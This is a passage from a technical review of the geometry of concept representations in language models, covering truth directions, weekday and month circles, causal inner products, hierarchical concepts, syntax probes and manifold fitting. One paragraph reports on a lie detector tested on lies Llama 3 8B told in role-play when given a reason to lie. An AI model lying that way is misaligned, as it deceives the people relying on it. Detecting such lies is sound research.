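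The loss function commonly used to train DAS rewards larger effects, so it will select such directions. In a task on film reviews, one learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B, taken from the last state before the output, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A large effect from a learned subspace is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a further control, in which researchers also swap random subspaces and count only the amount by which the learned subspace's effect exceeds theirs.

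### Truth in two dimensions

Marks and Tegmark found that plain and negated statements sometimes separated true from false in different directions. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two truth directions. They ran statements on six topics, with and without "not", through Llama 3 8B. They then modelled each activation at the closing full stop in layer 12 as

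a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without the "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp = (−1) × (−1) = 1. The second direction therefore tracks whether Paris and France belong together. This resembles the association that Marks and Tegmark suspected in smaller models and earlier layers.

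True and false plain statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and true and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). If t_G and t_P are orthogonal and equally long, these two differences are at right angles, so a difference in means from plain statements doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the two differences point in broadly opposite directions, and if t_G is longer, they point in broadly the same direction. If t_G grew gradually relative to t_P through the layers, the differences would go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, as Marks and Tegmark observed in Llama 2 13B.

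Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and for false statements separately in each dataset, then used PCA to check the number of dimensions. With plain statements alone, the first component accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance and the others for much less. With negated statements included, the first two components together accounted for more than 60 per cent, and their cosines with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93, respectively. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component. After the researchers removed the two directions, another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it was specific to that topic.

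Classifying a statement requires only t_G, with a small adjustment to the threshold for negated statements. A detector built this way did about as well as logistic regression on new topics, with 93.9 per cent accuracy against 94.5. On statements with "and" or "or", which neither had seen in training, it scored 75.1 per cent against 70.2. The researchers also tested both on 104 clear lies and truthful replies that Llama 3 8B produced in role-play scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie. The detector scored 95 per cent and logistic regression 79. The published version of *Truth is Universal* gives the detector's accuracy on lies as 94 per cent. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) reports a wider test, in which truth directions carried over well between short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly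 to other formats.

Truth takes up two dimensions here, but these may be two one-dimensional features rather than a single two-dimensional one. When the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements in both forms, τ gives no information about τp. The two directions then encode two independent yes-or-no facts, and separate probes can read each one without losing information.

### When a feature cannot be split

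Engels and colleagues defined the opposite case, a feature whose dimensions belong together. Take a feature f with several numbers, and consider only the inputs on which it is active. A researcher may rotate its coordinates, shift them by a constant and divide them into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if any such choice satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- It is separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
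- It is a mixture of two parts that never occur together, one of them with fewer dimensions: p(a, b) = w p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p₂(a, b), where w is between 0 and 1. The term δ(b) fixes b at zero, so in a share w of cases only a varies.

If no rotation and shift satisfies either condition, the feature is irreducible.

Latitude and longitude illustrate separability. Every place has both, but they are two features to the extent that one does not predict the other. Dog breeds illustrate a mixture if the model uses a one-hot code, in which each breed has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that breed and 0 for all others. Seven breeds then take up seven coordinates, only one of which is active at a time.

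Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b, and is 0 if the two are independent. In two dimensions, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each by counting points in a 40 × 40 grid.

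The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum is over all vectors v and constants c. In two dimensions, v·f + c = 0 is a line, and the square root is the typical distance of the points from it. With ε = 0.1, the band extends a tenth of that distance to either side. A high index means that the feature is often close to zero along some direction while it is active, as a mixture would be. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

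For example, the seven days of the week might be equally common and lie at equal intervals around a unit circle. Under most rotations, every day has a different value of a, so a identifies the day and therefore b, and the mutual information is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The mutual information is lowest when one day lies on the a axis. The other six days then form three pairs, each sharing a value of a, so for those six days a leaves two possible values of b, or one bit of uncertainty. The separability index is therefore 2.81 − 6/7 = 1.95 bits, whereas independent coordinates would give 0.

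A line can pass through at most two of the seven days, and the band around it is too thin to include a third, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 0.29. For seven equally common dog breeds in a one-hot code, v can select one breed's coordinate, which is zero for the other six, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86.

Under the strict definition, even the seven weekdays are a mixture, because two of them lie on a line and so form a lower-dimensional part. The same is true of any finite set of exact points, so the index is more useful here than the strict definition. If times between the days filled in the circle evenly, it would no longer be a mixture under the strict definition, and the index would fall to about 0.22.

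### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small they formed 1,000 groups and inspected about 500 by eye. Three groups contained clear circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. The researchers then ranked all the groups by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, but an alternative ranking put the months 105th. The circles tended to score highly, but so did other groups, and the researchers could not tell whether those were features they had failed to understand.

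The circles are usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active, which changes the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and again found circles for weekdays and months, but no other clear case. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. In a separate test, adding "very late on" before a day moved its activation towards the next day.

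To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The models answered this many correctly:

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than chance, so storing days in a circle is not enough to calculate with them. The researchers ran their patching tests on the other two models. They took the first five principal components of the activations at the day's token and fitted a linear map from these to points on a unit circle, one for each day. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced Monday's point in the resulting plane with Thursday's. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts so that other information about Monday could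 not interfere.

They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of both models, changing the position on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month. It usually had more effect than replacing all five components. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token.

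A plane taken from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, patching in the plane fitted to the principal components put the new answer's logit 2.58 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.01 for the autoencoder's plane. But the autoencoder's plane worked better in other layers. When the researchers used each plane at layer 6 without adjusting it, the autoencoder's gave a gap of 2.32, while with the other the new answer's logit was no longer higher than the original's.

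These results avoid one weakness of DAS. The researchers fitted the plane to the activations and the names of the days, not to the change in output, so the fitting did not favour planes that exaggerate the effect. But moving an activation from one day's position to another's would work for any arrangement of seven points in the plane, so these patches alone do not show that the circular order matters. In a further test at layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the researchers set the activation's position in the plane to points at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the centre, including many where no weekday lies. They concluded from the model's answers that it encodes the day in the angle.

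### Multi-dimensional does not mean non-linear

The weekday feature is a circle, but Engels and colleagues still consider it linear in one sense. It lies in a plane, a linear map can read both of its coordinates, and its contribution to the activation is one term in a sum. They write the activation as

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each f is an irreducible feature with one or more numbers and the columns of each V span its subspace. The subspaces of different features are nearly orthogonal. Of the linear representation hypothesis, this gives up only the claim about single dimensions.

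Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single running vector. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences stored the order of the symbols in the lengths of vectors rather than in their directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats these "onion" representations as plainly non-linear.

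A linear probe can fail when a network uses the length of vectors to encode information. For example, a hypothetical network could have two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and add the first symbol at full length and the second at a tenth of its length.

| Sequence | Activation | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | A |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | B |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | A |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | B |

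All four activations lie on one straight line, in the order of the table. The second symbol alternates along the line, so no single threshold separates A from B, and a linear probe for that symbol must fail. Reading the second symbol requires identifying the first from the larger entry, then subtracting it to leave a small remainder that gives the second. Patching along the line would replace both symbols, because both vary along it.

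These activations vary in only one dimension but store the second symbol non-linearly, whereas the weekday circle takes two dimensions and a linear map can read it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to compute with a variable it stores non-linearly.

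## Angles, distances and hierarchies among concepts

When two concepts each have a direction, researchers can measure the angle between them. Moving an activation along one direction raises its projection onto the other if the cosine of the angle is positive, lowers it if the cosine is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the directions are orthogonal. A small angle may reflect related meanings, but superposition also places unrelated features at less than right angles, and two probes can end up with similar directions because they share the same neutral training examples. The angle also depends on the choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, and the dot product is only one option.

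### Which directions count as orthogonal

A token's logit is the dot product λ·γ of a vector λ, computed from the context, and a fixed vector γ for that token. Park, Choe and Veitch point out, in the paper that defined linear concepts using pairs such as "king" and "queen", that replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves the logits unchanged for any invertible matrix A. A rotation preserves angles, but A can also stretch or skew the space and turn a right angle into any angle between 0 and 180 degrees. Training depends only on the outputs, so it does not single out one version as correct. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Ordinary angles are meaningful if only rotated copies count as the same, but not if copies under any invertible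 transformation do.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product that reflects how concepts relate in meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, as sex and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv and makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

To find M, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let the columns of G be the word directions of d mutually separable concepts, scaled to length 1 under M. Then GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. The columns of MG, which equals (Gᵀ)⁻¹, are the directions that change one concept at a time when added to the context vector. A word's dot products with these columns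 are its scores on the concepts. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, the covariance matrix of the scores is G⁻¹Σ(Gᵀ)⁻¹. Since the scores are uncorrelated, this matrix is diagonal, and so is its inverse:

GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D.

The inverse covariance therefore makes every pair of these directions orthogonal. The assumption does not determine the entries of D. Park, Choe and Veitch set D to the identity, which gives M = Σ⁻¹ and

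⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The effect appears in an invented two-dimensional model with four word vectors: king = (0, 0), queen = (2, 0), roi = (1, 1) and reine = (3, 1). The step from male to female is (2, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. Their covariance matrix Σ has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5).

| Pair of directions | Dot product | Ordinary angle | Causal inner product | Causal angle |
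|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 45° | 0 | 90° |
| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 90° | −2 | 117° |

The choice matters when changing a model's output. Adding (2, 0) to the context vector raises the logit of "queen" relative to "king" by 4, but it also raises that of "roi" relative to "king" by 2. Adding Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (2, −2) still raises "queen" by 4 relative to "king" and leaves the difference between the logits of "roi" and "king" unchanged.

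Park, Choe and Veitch tested the method on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including sex, plurals and pairs of languages. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences within its word pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts, these differences aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and most of the others were related in meaning, such as different verb forms. After "Long live the", a large enough step in the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

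The derivation applies only to the vectors at the model's output, but most probes read earlier layers. The ordinary dot product also often gives sensible results. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes this to gradient descent, which can favour solutions where independent concepts are almost orthogonal under that product.

### Hierarchies as orthogonal steps

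Some concepts cannot vary independently because one contains the other, as "animal" contains "mammal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to these cases. The method first whitens the word vectors by subtracting their average and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product. Each concept then has a vector with a length as well as a direction. The vector for "animal" should have the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all other words.

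This implies that the step from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent. Let a be the vector for animals, scaled so that its dot product with each animal word's vector is ‖a‖², and suppose for simplicity that the vector m for mammals is the average of the mammal words' vectors. Every mammal is an animal, so a·m is also ‖a‖², and a·(m − a) = 0. The step from "animal" to "mammal" therefore adds detail without changing the component along a. The step from "mammal" to "bird" is orthogonal to a for the same reason. Park and colleagues also derive that successive steps down the hierarchy, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, are orthogonal to each other.

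The vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four and a higher-dimensional equivalent for more. No corner lies in the flat region through the others, so no category's vector is a mixture of the rest. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites neural collapse as a precedent. In neural collapse, the last-layer activations of a trained classifier converge on the corners of a simplex, with one corner for each class.

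Park and colleagues tested the account on Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, using WordNet, a database that records which English nouns are kinds of others. They estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts from the words belonging to it. Each parent concept's vector was approximately orthogonal to the difference between its child's vector and its own, and the cosines between concept vectors reflected the concepts' distances in the hierarchy.

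### The same geometry in random categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on an online forum, reports the same patterns where they should not occur. The experiments applied Park and colleagues' code to five categories, each made up of about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories showed much the same orthogonality as the animal categories and also formed simplices. The animal categories kept this geometry when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although the two are opposites.

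Whitening and nesting together can produce this result. Whitening makes word vectors closer to orthogonal, and can make them exactly orthogonal if the model has at least as many dimensions as words. If n word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, their average p has squared length 1/n, and the average c of any subset has a dot product of 1/n with p. So p·(c − p) = 0 whatever the words mean. Gemma 2B has many more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so the result holds only approximately. Simplices are even weaker evidence, because a few random points in so many dimensions almost always form one.

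In a reply, Kiho Park reported that nesting could explain the orthogonality, but high dimension alone did not. Shuffling the vectors among the words removes the meaning of each category but keeps the child category's words inside the parent category, and the orthogonality remained. To disrupt the nesting, Park therefore split the data used to estimate each vector.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) estimated each vector from an independently chosen 70 per cent of the concept's words. In Gemma 2B, cosines with true parents were still near zero, while cosines with shuffled parents were clearly different. But this sampling does not remove the overlap between child and parent, because about 70 per cent of a child's chosen words are also among its parent's. With orthogonal word vectors that carry no meaning, a child one-fifth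 the size of its parent would have a cosine of −0.14 with the true parent and −0.41 with an unrelated parent of the same size. A gap between true and shuffled parents can therefore arise without any semantic geometry.

Nava and Wyart found better evidence by testing a different prediction. Words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often in text, and from this they derived that the principal components of the word vectors should separate the broad categories of a hierarchy first and the narrower ones later. In a small tree of organisms, the second component separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each top-level concept. The leading components of Gemma's word vectors matched the prediction much better than they did after the words were shuffled, with or without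 whitening.

The trained vectors therefore reflect the hierarchy. But in vectors built from the co-occurrence model alone, each parent vector was also nearly orthogonal to the steps from it to its children, so this pattern is not evidence of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

### Distances in a syntax tree

A sentence also has a hierarchy. In a dependency tree, each word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. In "The cat chases the mouse", both "cat" and "mouse" attach to "chases". The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, tests whether distances between activations match distances in this tree. It learns an inner product instead of deriving one. For words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes

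d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ).

Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference between d and the number of links separating the words in the tree. The matrix BᵀB has the same role as Σ⁻¹ in the causal inner product. B typically has 64 rows, as in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), so the probe uses at most 64 dimensions of the activation.

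Any tree fits exactly if squared distances are used and there are enough dimensions. If every link is a step of length 1 in its own orthogonal direction, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. For example, "chases" could be at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "mouse" at (0, 1). The squared distances are 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns. Unsquared distances of 1, 1 and 2 would force the three words onto a straight line, and a third noun attached to the verb could not then be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from both of the other nouns.

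The researcher recovers a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of correct links. The recovered tree has no labels or directions, so the correct tree is the same for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced the polar probe, which adds both. Distance still indicates whether two words are linked, and the direction of the vector between them indicates the type of link and which word is the head. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the additional training objective. After each vector is oriented according to its link, the probe is trained to align vectors for the same type of link and make vectors for different types orthogonal.

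In August 2026, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues re-examined the structural probe in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They trained probes on BERT-base, an early language model from Google, and four other models, using sentences from the Wall Street Journal. Besides the overall score, they calculated the share of correct links for each of 42 syntactic relations. The probes did best on relations with fairly fixed wording, such as set phrases and passive auxiliaries like "was" in "was eaten". They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency did not explain this gap, since adverbial clauses like that one were about as common as passive auxiliaries.

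For BERT-base, three properties of the relations accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in their scores: the average distance between the linked words in the sentence, the spread of those distances (both on a logarithmic scale), and the diversity of the head words (counting similar words as partly the same). With the other two properties held constant, scores were about 17 points lower for each doubling of the typical distance and about 8 points lower for each extra bit of diversity. The other four models showed similar effects.

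The effect of head diversity suggests that the geometry depends partly on the words a relation connects. If the models represented the relation in a fully abstract way, the probe should recover it equally well for any words. Vigneaux and colleagues also caution that the structural probe has not established that models use this information to process syntax.

### Angles between moral concepts

Reblitz-Richardson compared six moral probes in OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The probes correspond to the categories of Moral Foundations Theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each training pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic, and every probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly. The six directions overlapped but were far from identical, with a mean cosine of 0.26 between them.

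As a control, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes for non-moral concepts, such as tense, sentiment and topic, in the same way as the moral probes. These had a mean cosine of only 0.013, but it rose to 0.53 when their examples shared one set of 40 neutral statements. A shared set of neutral examples can therefore create a large overlap by itself, but the moral probes did not share one. The controls did not rule out that the moral probes overlapped because of emotional language instead of morality. The size of this overlap also depended on the method, since directions computed as differences in means had a mean cosine of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for probe weights.

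The angles did not reproduce the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind groups (loyalty, authority and sanctity). This is weak evidence against the division, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual 5 per cent significance level. Care and sanctity, which the theory places in different groups, appeared in the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers.

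Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes to detect dilemmas between two foundations, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The plane spanned by the two foundations' directions accounted for about 12 per cent of the squared length of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4 per cent for planes from unrelated pairs. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remainder as information specific to the conflict. But each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs of sentences in a 2,048-dimensional space, so some of the remainder may be noise.

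### Predicting errors from narrow angles

If two concepts have overlapping directions, a model may have trouble combining them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search*, a method for finding combinations that are likely to cause errors before running the model on them. They estimate the directions a₁, …, aₖ relevant to a combination from examples of its separate parts, then compute its compositional interference:

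CI = maxᵢ (1/k) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over all j other than i.

For two directions, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so 90 degrees gives 0 and 30 degrees gives 0.43. Nearly opposite directions also score highly because the absolute value removes the cosine's sign.

The first tests used small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". The training data covered 4 to 80 per cent of the possible commands. In every model whose accuracy was neither very low nor almost perfect, commands with higher interference had higher error rates. Command length and how often concepts appeared together in training did not explain this relationship.

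The researchers then tested open language models on two-step questions, using only cases where the model could answer each step separately. For "birth year of the author of *1984*", they compared the activations for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". They first subtracted the average activation for each type of prompt, since the raw angles mostly reflected prompt type. Across groups of questions with similar interference, accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B correlated with interference at −0.855. A correlation between group averages can be much stronger than one between individual questions, but interference also identified individual failures better than the overall error rate did.

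In a third test, Lu and colleagues took a fact's direction from an English prompt and represented another language by a subspace fitted to general text in that language. In every language tested, interference between the direction and the subspace helped predict which facts Llama 3.2 3B would get wrong, without any translated questions. In Qwen2.5-14B, interference did not help predict errors in Chinese, possibly because bilingual training allows the model to represent facts directly in Chinese.

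These results make angles useful for deciding which combinations to test first. They do not show that narrow angles cause the errors, because the researchers measured the angles in the language models without changing them. For example, a model might represent facts it has learned poorly at narrower angles and also make more errors on them.

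## Curved manifolds: how they are fitted and how they mislead

The distances discussed so far are straight-line distances in activation space. If a concept's values lie along a curve, the straight line between two of them may pass through activations that ordinary inputs never produce, and distance along the curve may describe the concept better. Researchers have to fit the curve before they can measure distance along it, and each fitting method relies on assumptions that can affect the result.

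### Two kinds of dimension and two kinds of distance

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat close up but may bend overall, like the surface of the Earth. Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, define a d-dimensional manifold as one on which d coordinates smoothly describe the neighbourhood of every point. The number d, called the intrinsic dimension, can be much smaller than the dimension of the flat region that contains the manifold. The weekday circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle fixes a position on it, but it takes up a plane within a space of thousands of dimensions. A curve that keeps turning in new directions also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the flat region that contains it may have dozens of dimensions, and PCA measures only the dimension of that region.

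Meila and Zhang give the example of an ethanol molecule. Its nine atoms have 27 coordinates, but the molecule changes shape mainly by rotating two groups of atoms, so its possible shapes lie near a two-dimensional surface. Most points on a straight line between two shapes are physically impossible arrangements. The natural distance is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold.

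If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart. The geodesic distance between them is 3 × 2π/7, or about 2.69, and the straight-line distance is 2 sin(3π/7), or about 1.95. For neighbouring days, the distances are 0.90 and 0.87. Going from one step to three therefore triples the geodesic distance but multiplies the straight-line distance by only 2.2.

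Researchers often use the word "manifold" loosely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) says the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and uses it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. The seven weekdays give only seven points, and infinitely many smooth curves pass through them. The path of a fitted curve between Monday and Tuesday is therefore a guess unless some input, such as "very late on Monday", produces an activation there.

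### A spline through the averages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves to activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and used PCA to reduce the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions. They then averaged the activations that shared a correct answer, which gave one point, or centroid, for each day. They drew a cubic spline through the centroids, joining neighbouring ones with pieces of cubic curve whose slope and curvature match where they meet. The researcher must specify the values, their order and whether the curve closes into a loop. The method assumes that activations change smoothly from one value to the next.

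They fitted a second curve to the model's answers, using the average probabilities it gave to each day. Distances along the two curves agreed closely. The table shows how well each measure of distance between activations correlates with distance along the answer curve.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
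| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The straight-line figure for the months is 0.53. It would be about 0.97 if both curves were evenly spaced flat circles, so the months do not lie on anything close to such a circle.

The high correlations along the curve are partly a product of the method. If the centroids had no order and were all equally far apart, a curve through them in any sequence would have steps of about equal length, so distance along it would be roughly proportional to the number of steps. If the answer curve also had even steps, the correlation would be close to 1, while the straight-line distances would all be the same and predict nothing. The plots show the days in order round a loop, but the correlations do not measure that order. The length of the curve would be a better test, because if the centroids follow the calendar, a curve through them in calendar order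 should be much shorter than curves through them in shuffled orders.

### Comparing named shapes

The researcher chooses the order in which a spline connects the values, so the spline cannot show whether a circle, a line or separate clusters would fit best. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) compares such shapes by defining each one with a formula for the ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between two values. In the examples below, the year is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

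| Shape | Ideal distance | From 19 January to 13 December |
|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.90 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.98 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 0.61 |
| Clusters | 0 for equal values, otherwise 1 | 1 |

For each shape, the method finds a matrix W that projects the activations x into three dimensions and minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)², summed over all pairs.

It then projects held-out activations and computes the stress S, the sum of the squared errors in their distances divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. The score is −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

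For sentences that gave three people's dates, a circle fitted best. For durations from one day to four years, the best fit was a line with logarithmic spacing, but Tiblias and colleagues warn that the durations in their dataset were also spaced logarithmically, which may explain the result. For the positions of cities, a sphere fitted best in Llama 3.2 3B, scoring 2.29 against 2.12 for the next-best shape. Scores are often this close, and they suggest that a model may hold several geometries for one concept. The method requires labelled values and a list of candidate shapes, and it cannot discover a shape that is not on the list.

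Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compare shapes by how probable they make the activations. They use a limiting case of the Gaussian process latent variable model, a statistical model that treats the map from hidden coordinates to data as unknown and averages over the possibilities. Here the coordinate is a known concept value v, and the map is a weighted sum of chosen functions of v:

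z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise,

where z is the activation's position within a subspace found by a probe. For a circle, φ contains cos ωv and sin ωv. A helix adds v itself. A "ribbon", which is a helix whose radius changes with v, also adds v cos ωv and v sin ωv, and a torus combines circles with two different periods. Averaging over all possible weights W gives the evidence for the shape. Extra functions lower the evidence unless they improve the fit enough. A shape also has to beat a cubic polynomial by 5 units of log evidence, which means making the activations about 150 times as probable. The researcher must supply the values, the candidate shapes, a model of the noise and a prior distribution for W.

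Kumar and colleagues applied this to two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models. Of 1,457 fits, the ribbon had the most evidence in 1,208, the torus in 230 and the plain circle in four. These results rank the candidates but do not show that the activations follow a ribbon closely. In the strongly supported comparisons for core concepts such as the sum and the carry, the median lead over the cubic polynomial was 10,866 units. The lead can be this large because the statistical model treats every activation as independent evidence, so even a small but consistent departure from a circle can count heavily against the circle.

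A well-supported shape may also come from a different concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so any geometry found for that digit could come from the product 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the subspaces of such related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. The shape's advantage over the cubic polynomial grew in 19 per cent of 1,330 cases, and they attribute only these shapes to the concept being studied.

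### Holes that persist

Persistent homology can detect a loop without a formula for its shape. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) uses a common version, which joins every pair of points closer than a threshold, fills in each triangle that this forms, and gradually raises the threshold. A loop is "born" at one threshold and "dies" at a higher one, once triangles have filled it in. The difference between the two thresholds is the loop's persistence. Short-lived loops are usually noise, so a long-lived one suggests real structure.

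For the seven days on a unit circle, adjacent days join at a threshold of 0.87 and form a loop. Days two steps apart join at 1.56, but the resulting triangles don't fill the loop. At 1.95 every pair is joined and the loop is filled, so its persistence is 1.95 − 0.87 = 1.08.

The method needs a set of points and a measure of the distance between them. In work on concepts, the points are usually centroids, so researchers still have to group the activations by value. They do not have to specify the order of the values, but the method cannot detect it either, because shuffling the days around the circle would leave the loop unchanged.

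In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) used prompts that placed unrelated nouns in an invented cycle, then looked for loops among the nouns' centroids. In Gemma-4 31B, the most persistent loop lasted 11.5 times as long as the most persistent loop among random points. When the prompt arranged nouns in a tree, the ratio was 2.0 in Gemma but still 4.7 in Qwen-3.5 27B. David and Fomin treat the test only as confirmation, because 7 to 12 points produce few loops to compare.

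The choice of distance can determine whether data appear to form a ring. Marchetti analysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth and found one dominant loop with cosine distance, but several loops of moderate persistence with ordinary distance. Marchetti prefers cosine distance and concludes that the teeth form a ring. However, cosine distance ignores how far each point is from the average, so it can make a filled disc around the average look like a ring. The risk is high here because the points lie close to a plane, with two principal components holding 94 per cent of the variance.

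### Projecting an activation onto its own tangent space

The methods above examine one labelled concept at a time, but *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide a whole activation into straight and curved parts without labels. The tangent space at a point is the set of directions in which a small movement stays on the manifold, to a first approximation. If a feature has a single direction, changing its value moves the activation along that direction, so the feature's contribution lies in the tangent space. If the feature is a position on a circle centred on the origin, its contribution points outwards, at right angles to the tangent. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear contributions and remove the circular ones.

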